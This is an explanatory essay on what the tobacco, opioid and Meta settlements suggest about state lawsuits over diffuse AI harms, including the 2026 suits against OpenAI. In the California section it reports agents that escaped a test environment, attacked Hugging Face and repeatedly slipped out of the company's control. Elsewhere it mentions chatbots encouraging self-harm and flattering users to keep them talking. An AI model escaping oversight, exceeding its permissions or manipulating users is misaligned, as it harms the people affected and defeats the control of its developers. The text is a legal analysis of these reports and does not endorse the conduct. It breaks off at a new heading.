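# What the Tobacco and Opioid Settlements Teach About Compensating and Reducing Widespread AI Harm

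## The settlements compared, and what makes an AI harm diffuse

A mass settlement ends many lawsuits over the same harm in one agreement. The plaintiffs drop their claims, and in return the defendant pays, often over many years, and usually promises to change how it does business. The United States has used such agreements for some of its worst public health disasters. Cigarette makers settled with 46 states in 1998, and since 2021 opioid companies have signed national agreements with states, counties and cities. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with most states over harm to children and teenagers. All three were negotiated by state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who can sue companies on behalf of a state and its residents. Some attorneys general are now trying the same approach on artificial intelligence (AI). Florida, California and eight other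 states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

How well the approach carries over depends partly on what the earlier agreements contained, and partly on what kind of harm AI does.

### What makes a harm diffuse

A harm is diffuse when it affects so many people, or is so hard to trace to one cause in any one person, that individual lawsuits seldom deal with it. Three features tend to make a harm diffuse, and a given harm may have one or more of them.

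A diffuse harm may be small for each person, or it may be rare. If a phone company overcharges 50 million customers by four dollars each, it gains $200 million and no customer has a reason to hire a lawyer. A serious loss can also escape notice if it affects only one user in many thousands, because each family sees a private misfortune and only someone who can look across all the users will find a pattern.

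Cause and effect may show up only in statistics. Let r₀ be the yearly rate of an illness among people who do not use a product, and r₁ the rate among people who do. If nothing else is known about a sick user, the chance that the product caused the illness is about (r₁ − r₀) / r₁. A plaintiff in a US civil case normally has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury, so this fraction has to exceed one half, which happens only when the product more than doubles the risk. A product that raises the rate of a common illness by 20 percent yields a fraction of one sixth. It may injure a million people, and on statistics alone every one of them would lose in court. (The formula is a simplification. It misses cases in which a product brings on sooner an illness that would have come anyway.)

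Several companies could also plausibly be at fault. A pill that starts an addiction passes from a manufacturer to a wholesaler to a pharmacy, and each can blame the others, the doctor or the patient.

Smoking litigation shows that an individual plaintiff may lose even with strong statistics. By the mid-1950s studies indicated that cigarettes caused well over half of lung cancer deaths among men, which by the formula above should have been enough. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) traces what happened to the smokers who sued. Between 1954 and the early 1990s they filed hundreds of claims (estimates run from about 275 to more than 800), roughly two dozen reached trial, and no plaintiff won a verdict that lasted. Proof was expensive, since a smoker needed experts in pathology, cancer, epidemiology and advertising. The companies raised the cost further by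 refusing to settle any case for any amount, questioning plaintiffs' neighbours and childhood friends, and obtaining court orders that stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing documents with one another. Their lawyers questioned one dying smoker, Rose Cipollone, for four days, including about whether she bit her fingernails. Plaintiffs who reached a jury faced a widespread belief that smokers had chosen the risk. Early private suits over opioids, at least 1,400 of them with some 5,000 plaintiffs, fared little better.

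AI harms vary considerably in how diffuse they are. Mental-health crises among chatbot users are rare and severe, but they also happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so the company's contribution may appear only as a raised rate. Fraud has all three features of a diffuse harm. A scammer can write a message with any of several chatbots or with none, the victim seldom learns which, and many victims lose too little to sue over. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

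Data misuse is diffuse in a simpler way. If a chatbot maker passes private conversations to advertisers without permission, each user loses something small and hard to price, but there is one obvious defendant, and its records may show whose conversations it passed on. With job losses, each worker loses a lot, but the cause is hard to establish. An employer may cut staff because of software, a weak economy or bad management, and the software may combine products from several firms. There is also no obvious legal claim against the seller of a labour-saving tool.

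### Four kinds of settlement

**Tobacco.** In the mid-1990s more than 40 states sued the cigarette companies, alleging that they had hidden health risks and manipulated nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. In June 1997 the states and the industry agreed on a national plan that included federal regulation of tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and the Senate bill failed in the summer of 1998. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had meanwhile made their own settlements, worth $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), a smaller version of the national plan that needed no federal law, with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001), a review by Congress's auditing agency, puts the original estimate of the payments at about $206 billion over the first 25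 years.

Sources differ on what the money was for. The GAO review describes it as reimbursement for past costs, such as the bills of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. NAAG, the association of attorneys general, gives the purpose in *The Master Settlement Agreement* as reducing smoking, especially among the young, partly through the payments themselves, which raise the price of cigarettes. The states may spend the money on anything. Payments continue for as long as the participating companies sell cigarettes in the country. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that, through 2025, the states had received $171.2 billion under the MSA, and the four states that settled earlier had received another $37.2 billion. The MSA figure is well under the original estimate, partly because payments shrink as cigarette sales fall.

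**Opioids.** More than 900,000 Americans have died of opioid overdoses since 1999, first mainly from prescription painkillers, later from heroin and fentanyl. The list of defendants is much longer than for tobacco. National Opioid Settlements (2024), the official website for the main agreements, lists the amounts. In 2021 the three largest drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion over at most nine. In 2022 the drugmakers Teva and Allergan and the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay up to $18.5 billion in total. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, settled through its bankruptcy. That deal took effect in May 2026 and provides at least $7.4 billion over 15 years, most of it from the Sackler family, which owned the company.

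*Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) puts the expected total from all opioid settlements at about $60 billion over nearly two decades. The *Global Settlement Tracker* (Opioid Settlement Tracker, 2026) had reached $58.58 billion in April, including a $774 million deal with the grocery chain Albertsons that was not yet final. Counting only deaths, $60 billion is roughly $67,000 per death, although the companies that settled did not sell the heroin or illicit fentanyl behind many of those deaths.

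This time the purpose is explicit, and at least 85 percent of what the 2021 and 2022 agreements send to states and local governments must go to abatement, which means reducing a continuing harm rather than compensating people for past harm. The rule has not prevented questionable purchases, many by counties and cities, as CBS News' *Dubious buys raise alarm over local control of opioid cash* (2026) describes. Almost none of the money goes to the people who were hurt. The Purdue deal is the exception among the major settlements. People who can show harm from Purdue drugs that a doctor prescribed to them will get about $16,000 at most, according to WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement by the numbers* (2026).

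**Class-action funds.** In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the result binds the whole group except members who opt out where the rules allow it. No government has to take part. If the case settles, the defendant pays into a fund, a judge decides whether the terms are fair, and class members apply for their share. If paying them is impractical because they are unknown or their shares are too small to send, the court may direct money to a related charity or research body, which lawyers call a cy pres award. *Nipping it in the Bud* (Ninan, 2025) notes in a short history of the tobacco suits that cigarette companies also began settling with classes of plaintiffs in the 1990s.

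The AI industry already has a large settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. There were many claimants, but their harm was hardly diffuse, because lawyers could list the books and look up who owned the rights. A fund of this kind works best where such a list exists.

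**Meta.** The states accused Meta of designing features that led children and teenagers to use its apps compulsively, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Trial began in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and the parties announced a settlement on August 26. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate settlement, for a total of roughly $18 billion. Of the $17.1 billion, Meta owes at least $12.1 billion over ten years and the other $5 billion only if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*.

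Two states stayed out of the Meta settlement, Newsday reported. New Mexico had already won its own case against the company at trial, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms too weak. For the states that signed, the limits on young people's use matter as much as the money. The default is two hours a day, with a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. A large part of that is for preventing or repairing harm to young Californians, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), though the legislature and governor will choose the programmes.

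| | Who sued | Who pays | How much, for how long | Is spending restricted? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Master Settlement Agreement (1998)** | 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories; four other states settled earlier | Four cigarette makers at first, more than 45 companies later | About $206 billion estimated for the first 25 years; no end date | No | An independent auditor for the payments; the association of attorneys general for payments and conduct |
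| **National opioid settlements (from 2021)** | States, counties and cities | Drugmakers, distributors and pharmacy chains | About $60 billion for all opioid settlements, Purdue included; 6 to 18 years, depending on the company | Mostly: at least 85% of state and local money must go to abatement | A shared clearinghouse for distributors' shipments; an independent monitor for Purdue's successor |
| **Class-action funds** | A few named people, for the whole class | The defendant | Varies; $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes: class members, or sometimes a related charity | The judge who approves the terms; an administrator who pays the claims |
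| **Meta (2026)** | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories; Texas separately | Meta | $12.1 to $17.1 billion over ten years, plus more than $1 billion for Texas | In part, as in California | An independent auditor who reports to a committee of attorneys general; the courts |

### How a settlement works, and why defendants sign

A settlement starts as a contract in which the plaintiffs give up the claims listed in a clause called a release, and the defendant agrees to pay and to follow certain rules of conduct. When a state is the plaintiff, a judge often enters the terms as a consent judgment, a court order that both sides have accepted. The judge can then enforce the order if the company breaks its promises. A company can settle without admitting wrongdoing, as Meta and the opioid companies that settled in 2021 did.

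Binding dozens of governments takes longer than binding one. Each state that signed the MSA had to get approval from its own courts, and no state could receive money until 80 percent of the states, accounting for 80 percent of the payments, had done so, which took a year. The 2021 and 2022 opioid agreements instead gave counties and cities a financial incentive to join, because the companies would pay more as more of them did. Lawyers for the local governments had worked for years alongside the attorneys general to reach those terms, with help from mediators and from Dan Polster, the federal judge in charge of the consolidated opioid suits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's agreement only hours after the parties filed it.

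The cigarette makers agreed to pay the states billions of dollars without losing a verdict, although for four decades they had refused to pay any smoker anything. A 1980 R.J. Reynolds memorandum, which Engstrom and Rabin quote, gives the reason for the refusals: if the industry lost or settled even one case, thousands of other smokers would ask for money too. Settling with the states, by contrast, closed off a whole category of claims. Under the MSA, the states gave up past and future claims for their smoking-related costs, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Residents kept their individual claims, but the companies had a long record of defeating those. The opioid distributors had a similar motive. They described their 2021 deal as a step toward "broad resolution of governmental opioid claims", as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson,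 drug distributors finalize $26B opioid settlement*.

Price matters as well. The four states whose case against Meta was on trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta can owe at most $17.1 billion under the main agreement, or about 9 percent of that. If Meta thought it had more than a 9 percent chance of losing the full amount, settling was cheaper, even before counting the 47 other jurisdictions in the deal. This estimate is crude, since a judge might have awarded far less than the states asked for, but Meta could afford the settlement even if a trial would have cost it less. It had earned about $16 billion in its latest quarter. In NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, Engstrom, one of the two scholars of the tobacco suits, called the payment "not exactly pocket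 change" and "hardly a body blow".

The settlement also ended a trial. A former insider had testified that the company was obsessed with user numbers, and the head of Instagram had just been asked about safety features that few teenagers used. The agreement does not affect the thousands of suits by families and others, which continue, and it expressly sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions.

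The states had their own reasons to stop in the second week. They could have lost, and an appeal could have held up the money for years. Engstrom also thought some of the changes to Meta's apps would have been hard to obtain through legislation. Tobacco offers some support for this view, because the MSA imposed marketing restrictions a few months after the Senate failed to pass a tobacco bill.

### An example company

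A made-up case makes the effect of diffuseness easier to calculate. The example company makes a chatbot and has 100 million users in the United States, $40 billion in yearly revenue and 60 percent of its market. Its critics say that each year the chatbot causes a serious mental-health crisis in one user out of 10,000 and helps scammers take an average of $10 per user.

If each of the 10,000 crises a year costs the public $20,000 in emergency care, hospital stays and police time, the total is $200 million. The fraud adds $1 billion, and the two together equal 3 percent of the company's revenue.

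On these figures the fraud does five times as much financial damage, but the crises are far more likely to lead to individual lawsuits against the company. The $20,000 is only the public's share of the cost. A person who is permanently injured, or the family of someone who dies, loses much more. Suppose such a claim is worth $2 million, preparing it costs $200,000, and the lawyer keeps a third if it succeeds. The lawyer breaks even with a 30 percent chance of winning, and many lawyers would take that case.

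The evidence may also be good enough for individual lawsuits. If one user in 1,000 would have had a comparable crisis anyway, there would be 100,000 crises a year without the chatbot and 110,000 with it, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is about 9 percent. A plaintiff with only these statistics would lose. But unlike cigarettes, chatbots leave a written record of what they told each user, and a transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm can help show that it caused that person's crisis. Families have already brought such suits against chatbot makers. These suits will reach the best-documented of the 10,000 cases but leave most of the others, and much of the $200 million in public costs, uncompensated.

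The fraud almost never reaches court, because a lawyer's one-third share of $10 is $3.33 and filing a case in federal court costs about $400. The $10 average can hide larger losses. If one user in 500 lost $5,000 to a scam written with the company's chatbot and everyone else lost nothing, 200,000 victims would have losses worth recovering, but a third of $5,000 would not pay for a single expert witness.

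These victims also could not easily show that they had the right defendant. If scammers use chatbots for half of all such frauds, and choose among them as other customers do, the chance that the example company's product was involved in any one fraud is half of 60 percent, or 30 percent. That is below one half for every victim, including the 200,000 whom the company's chatbot did help to cheat.

The same 30 percent is useful to a state that sues over all the losses together. If the state could prove $3.3 billion in total losses and a 30 percent share, it could attribute about $1 billion to the company without identifying who wrote any particular message, provided that a court accepted that kind of proof.

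## Finding a legal claim that fits a widely spread harm

A state seeking to hold the example company liable for 30 percent of all fraud losses would have one well-known precedent for the method. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, without showing which company had made the pills. Each maker would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made them. Only a few other states adopted the rule, and their courts have mostly limited it to products that are identical across makers, which chatbots are not. After smokers had sued and lost for 40 years, the states that sued the cigarette companies found a broader way to use statistics.

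### Why smokers lost and Mississippi did not

Early lawsuits by smokers depended on what the companies could have known. In 1960 a federal jury in Miami found that cigarettes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer, but also that American Tobacco could not have foreseen it, so his family got nothing.

By the 1980s the dangers were public knowledge and cigarette packs had carried warnings for years, so the companies argued that smokers had known the risks. In 1988, a New Jersey jury in Rose Cipollone's case put 80 percent of the blame on her and 20 percent on Liggett, one of the companies whose brands she had smoked. Under state law, a plaintiff who bore more than half of the blame could recover nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on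 warning labels barred part of the case, and the family dropped it. In 1990 a Mississippi jury found American Tobacco at fault for the death of another smoker, Nathan Horton, but awarded his family no money.

Plaintiffs had to prove separately in each case that smoking had caused their illness. A plaintiff's doctor could testify that smoking causes most lung cancers, and the company would answer with a pathologist who thought the plaintiff's tumour was an unusual type, as happened in Cipollone's case.

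In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent through Medicaid and other programmes on treating sick smokers. The idea came from Michael Lewis, a small-town lawyer who had visited a dying smoker and wondered who was paying for her care. The companies could not plausibly argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Moore also filed in chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury, to keep the case away from jurors who might blame smokers for their own illnesses.

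With the state as plaintiff, statistics could prove much more. Suppose a quarter of a state's Medicaid patients smoke, and a smoker's care costs 40 percent more on average than a non-smoker's. Smoking then accounts for 0.4 of every 1.4 dollars spent on smokers, or about 29 percent. A smoker who had to show that smoking more probably than not caused one particular hospital stay would lose on that figure. The state pays for all the stays and has no need to know which ones smoking caused. If p is the share of patients who smoke and R is a smoker's average cost divided by a non-smoker's, the fraction of all spending due to smoking is

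p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)),

which here is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9 percent. A state that spends $1 billion a year on these patients has spent about $91 million of it on smoking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, made a national estimate of this kind in 1994. It attributed $50 billion of the previous year's medical spending to smoking, with public programmes paying more than 40 percent of the bill.

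Florida wrote the method into law in 1994 with a statute that let the state prove causation with statistics, divided liability by market share, and barred the companies from arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the statute in 1996, but ruled that the state had to identify the patients whose bills it was claiming so that the companies could challenge individual payments.

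No state won a final judgment on the cost theory. The companies argued that smokers who die young save the state money on pensions and nursing homes, and that a state's loss is only a by-product of the smoker's. The second argument did well in court. Federal appeals courts dismissed similar suits by union health funds because the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct, and Iowa's supreme court rejected that state's cost claims in 1998. Minnesota got furthest, settling in May 1998 after a long trial, but by then its case rested largely on consumer fraud and antitrust law. Mississippi's theory helped bring the companies to a settlement, but it never survived a full appeal, and a defendant that litigated it to a final judgment might well win.

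An AI company could also borrow the argument about savings. It would want credit if its chatbots talked some users out of a crisis or spared them a visit to a doctor. This argument would be more respectable than the tobacco companies' and harder to answer.

### What each claim has to prove

**Cost recovery** returns only what the government spent, so it does not compensate families for their own losses. A state also cannot recover the cost of illness caused by lawful and careful conduct, which is why the states suing tobacco companies put so much effort into showing that the companies had lied.

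**Consumer protection** claims need the least proof of cause. Florida's courts define a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state does not have to trace anyone's illness to the deception. It can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known its conduct was deceptive.

A penalty's size depends on what the court counts as one violation. In 2012 an Arkansas judge fined a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson about $1.2 billion over its marketing of the drug Risperdal, mostly by counting each of some 240,000 prescriptions as a $5,000 violation. The state's supreme court threw out the fine two years later, ruling that the statute behind most of it did not apply to a drugmaker.

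**Product liability** compensates people injured by a defective product. The plaintiff has to show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that a safer design was feasible, but usually not that the maker was careless. This suits a family with a damning chatbot transcript. But the plaintiff still has to prove what caused the individual injury, and product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, such as money lost to a scammer.

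**Public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Courts traditionally applied it to blocked roads and polluted rivers. The state has to show that the defendant contributed substantially to the interference, but not that it was the only contributor. The court can then order the defendant to stop or to pay for abatement. A California case extended the claim to lead paint, and in 2019 three companies that had promoted the paint for use in homes decades earlier agreed to pay $305 million toward removing it. Public nuisance fits a continuing harm with many contributors better than the other claims do, but judges disagree about whether it covers the sale of a lawful product.

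### Public nuisance in the opioid cases

Oklahoma tested the theory first, dropping its other claims before trial and arguing only that Johnson & Johnson's marketing of painkillers had created a public nuisance. In 2019 Judge Thad Balkman agreed and ordered the company to pay $572 million, which he cut to $465 million after correcting an arithmetic error. The sum covered one year of a clean-up plan that the state expected to run for decades.

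The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021 by five votes to one. The majority wrote that Oklahoma had limited public nuisance to crimes and disputes over the use of property. It also held that the harm was to individual patients rather than to a right held in common, and that Johnson & Johnson, which had sold about 3 percent of the state's prescription opioids, had no control over the pills after selling them. The majority worried that almost any maker of a risky product could face the same suit. Because the state had dropped its other claims, it recovered nothing from the trial, though Purdue and Teva had settled beforehand.

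In Ohio, a statute blocked the public nuisance claim. Lake and Trumbull counties had won a jury verdict against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, and Judge Polster had ordered the pharmacies to pay $650.6 million over 15 years. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability law had abolished public nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product, which removed the basis for the award. Two justices would have let the counties keep seeking abatement.

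The West Virginia litigation has slowly gone the other way. The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued the three big distributors, which had shipped 81 million doses to an area of about 100,000 people over eight years. Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022, partly because he thought West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a legal drug. The federal appeals court referred that question to the state's supreme court, which declined to answer it in May 2025. In October 2025 the appeals court decided the question itself, reversed Faber and sent the case back to the trial court.

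Local governments have won at least one clear ruling that was never overturned on appeal. In 2022 a federal judge found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling suspicious prescriptions, and the company settled for $230 million the next year. But overall, public nuisance has a poor record in court for a theory that helped bring in about $60 billion. Most of that money came from companies that settled rather than risk a trial, so it doesn't show that courts accept the claim.

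Some of the objections that defeated these cases apply less well to a chatbot. A drugmaker loses control of a pill when it sells it. A company like OpenAI runs each conversation on its own servers and can change the model overnight or close an account, so a court that cared about control would have to treat it differently. This argument does not work against a company that publishes a model for anyone to download. Whether the Ohio ruling applies depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. A company that persuaded an Ohio court that its chatbot was not a product might escape product liability but expose itself to nuisance claims. The Oklahoma court's view that many private injuries do not add up to a public one applies equally to AI.

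### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico has so far succeeded in combining consumer protection and nuisance claims against Meta. Its attorney general sued in 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about the safety of children on its apps. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. The nuisance claim, which a judge heard without the jury, brought another $567 million for abatement. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the total at $942 million and describes the case as the model for the newer suits against OpenAI.

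A state that pleads both claims can still recover on one if an appeals court rejects the other. Oklahoma lost its entire award on appeal, two years after winning it. New Mexico may need the protection of a second claim because Meta said after the verdict that it would appeal, although the $375 million rests on the older and safer law.

### The suits against OpenAI

Eleven states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026. Ten of the suits are mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users, while California's is about how the company tests unreleased models.

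Florida sued first, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and contains ten counts. Four are consumer protection claims, alleging practices that were unfair, unconscionable, deceptive, or in breach of federal rules on children's data. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The alleged harms include help given to mass shooters, encouragement of suicide, teenagers' dependence on the chatbot and a general decline in critical thinking.

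Florida wants civil penalties, damages (including punitive damages), and orders stopping OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalty could reach $200 million, and the state would not need to prove that any child became ill. The negligence and product counts are weaker in this respect because, although Florida claims damages for injuries to its "general public", the people who were hurt would ordinarily have to prove those injuries one at a time. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in late September the state also asked for an order blocking OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

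Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, help with violence, encouragement of delusions, and a design that flatters users to keep them talking. They also object to the collection of children's data, for which Montana relies on its privacy law. Iowa adds a count on the testing of autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Texas filed a consumer protection suit against OpenAI and Altman on October 23 (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

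These complaints closely resemble the ones against Meta. Suing over a company's statements helps a state because it can use the company's own advertising and internal warnings as evidence. The approach is also limited, because a court could find that OpenAI lied about safety and still have no reason to decide how many people ChatGPT hurt.

OpenAI's fullest reply appears in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The company said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It added that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. These figures are a weak answer to the allegation,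 because rare, severe harm could occur without changing them much. The new teenage version, which OpenAI introduced in August, may weaken the case for an injunction, but it does not address penalties for earlier conduct.

**California** sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. It concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models that had got out of a test environment. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for its tests, missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks and learned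 of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has resisted subpoenas for the details.

California may have the strongest nuisance claim of the eleven states. It blames OpenAI for a dangerous activity that escaped from the company's own premises, rather than for what a customer did with a product after a sale. That is close to a traditional nuisance case about a leaking chemical store, so the Ohio ruling and the Oklahoma objection about control have little force against it. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 escapes would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. The penalty would be large only if a court counted each customer whom the company misled about its safeguards as a separate violation. The order to abate is probably worth more to the state than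 the penalties.

When other states raised its agents' behaviour in October, OpenAI said that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's figure of 80 losses of control does not necessarily contradict this, because most of them may have been minor.

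### The defences

OpenAI's arguments in private suits suggest how it will respond to the states. Three suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company also said it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone. These are good defences to negligence and product liability claims, but they matter much less to a claim that OpenAI deceived the people who signed up.

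**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main legal defense of social media companies, but it has not fully protected them from states that sue over design and deception. In 2024, a New Mexico judge refused to dismiss the Meta case on Section 230 grounds. In the multistate case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers used the law to narrow the claims but did not end them. A chatbot maker has a weaker argument than Meta because its chatbot writes the words. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI. The company could reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. No appeals court had settled the question by December 2026.

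**Free speech** is a more serious defence. If a chatbot's answers are speech under the First Amendment, a state cannot easily punish a company for their content. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She was ruling at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The issue has come up again in the Florida State University cases, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

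States can avoid part of this problem by suing over the company's promises under consumer protection law. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so such a claim survives even if the chatbot's own words are protected speech. The company would probably argue that a phrase like "safety is core to our mission" is too vague to deceive anyone. That argument is plausible for the mission statement, but less so for the more specific line Florida quotes, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

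**Federal pre-emption** means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject, as the cigarette labelling law did in the Cipollone case. OpenAI tried a version of this argument when Florida sued it. The state's complaint cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on children's data, but says all its claims arise under state law. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, arguing that it raised federal questions (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, ruling that complete pre-emption did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

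The ruling on complete pre-emption decides only which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA bars the claim about children's data. An appeals court rejected a similar argument from Google in 2022, holding that COPPA allows state laws that forbid the same conduct.

Congress could also pass a law that protects AI companies from state suits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said there will be "no liability shield" for AI safety risks (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). That was a statement of policy, which a later administration or Congress could reverse.

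### Which AI harms fit which claim

| Harm | Best available claim | Main obstacle | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking children's or other users' data without consent | Consumer protection, privacy law | Agreeing on the number of violations | Good |
| False promises about safety or accuracy | Consumer protection | Vague promises may not count | Good |
| Severe mental-health crises | Product liability for documented cases; consumer protection and cost recovery for the rest | Proof of cause; free speech | Fair |
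| AI agents that escape a test and attack others | Public nuisance, consumer protection | Small penalties if the court counts incidents | Fair |
| Fraud by scammers who use a chatbot | Public nuisance | The scammer's own crime; states differ on nuisance | Weak |
| Damage to public information | Consumer protection, for the company's own claims | Free speech; no way to measure the loss | Weak |
| Lost jobs | None | No legal wrong | None |
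| A catastrophe that has not happened | An injunction or abatement order | Nobody has an injury to claim for | Partial |

Job losses are the hardest harm to fit to a legal claim, although the total loss could be the largest on the list. A company that sells a tool that does a worker's job well has not deceived the buyer or sold a defective product, and American law does not treat losing out to a competitor or a machine as an injury. A state could add up its extra spending on unemployment benefits, as Mississippi added up its hospital bills, but it could not recover the money without showing a wrongful act. Compensation for displaced workers would have to come from taxes or new legislation.

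Damage to public information would be hard to litigate as a public nuisance, even though everyone shares that information. The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, and a court would struggle to determine how much worse informed the public is and whose fault that is. Florida's complaint shows how loosely such harm can be measured. It cites an international study that found errors in around 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news, but that figure counts any significant problem, including poor sourcing. About 20 percent of the answers had major accuracy problems. Florida sensibly uses the figure as evidence that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's reliability, a claim a court can decide.

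The complaints already mention catastrophic risk. Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Florida's design-defect count mentions that OpenAI's own leaders have warned of human extinction. Such statements may be useful evidence that the company knew its technology was dangerous. They cannot support damages, because damages compensate for a loss and neither catastrophe has happened.

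Orders about future conduct do not have that limitation. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI's safety failures posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026) and that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Abatement is meant for continuing dangers, and a court can order it before anyone is badly hurt. But a court cannot easily use it to make a company pay in proportion to a danger that did not materialise.

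### Punitive damages for near misses

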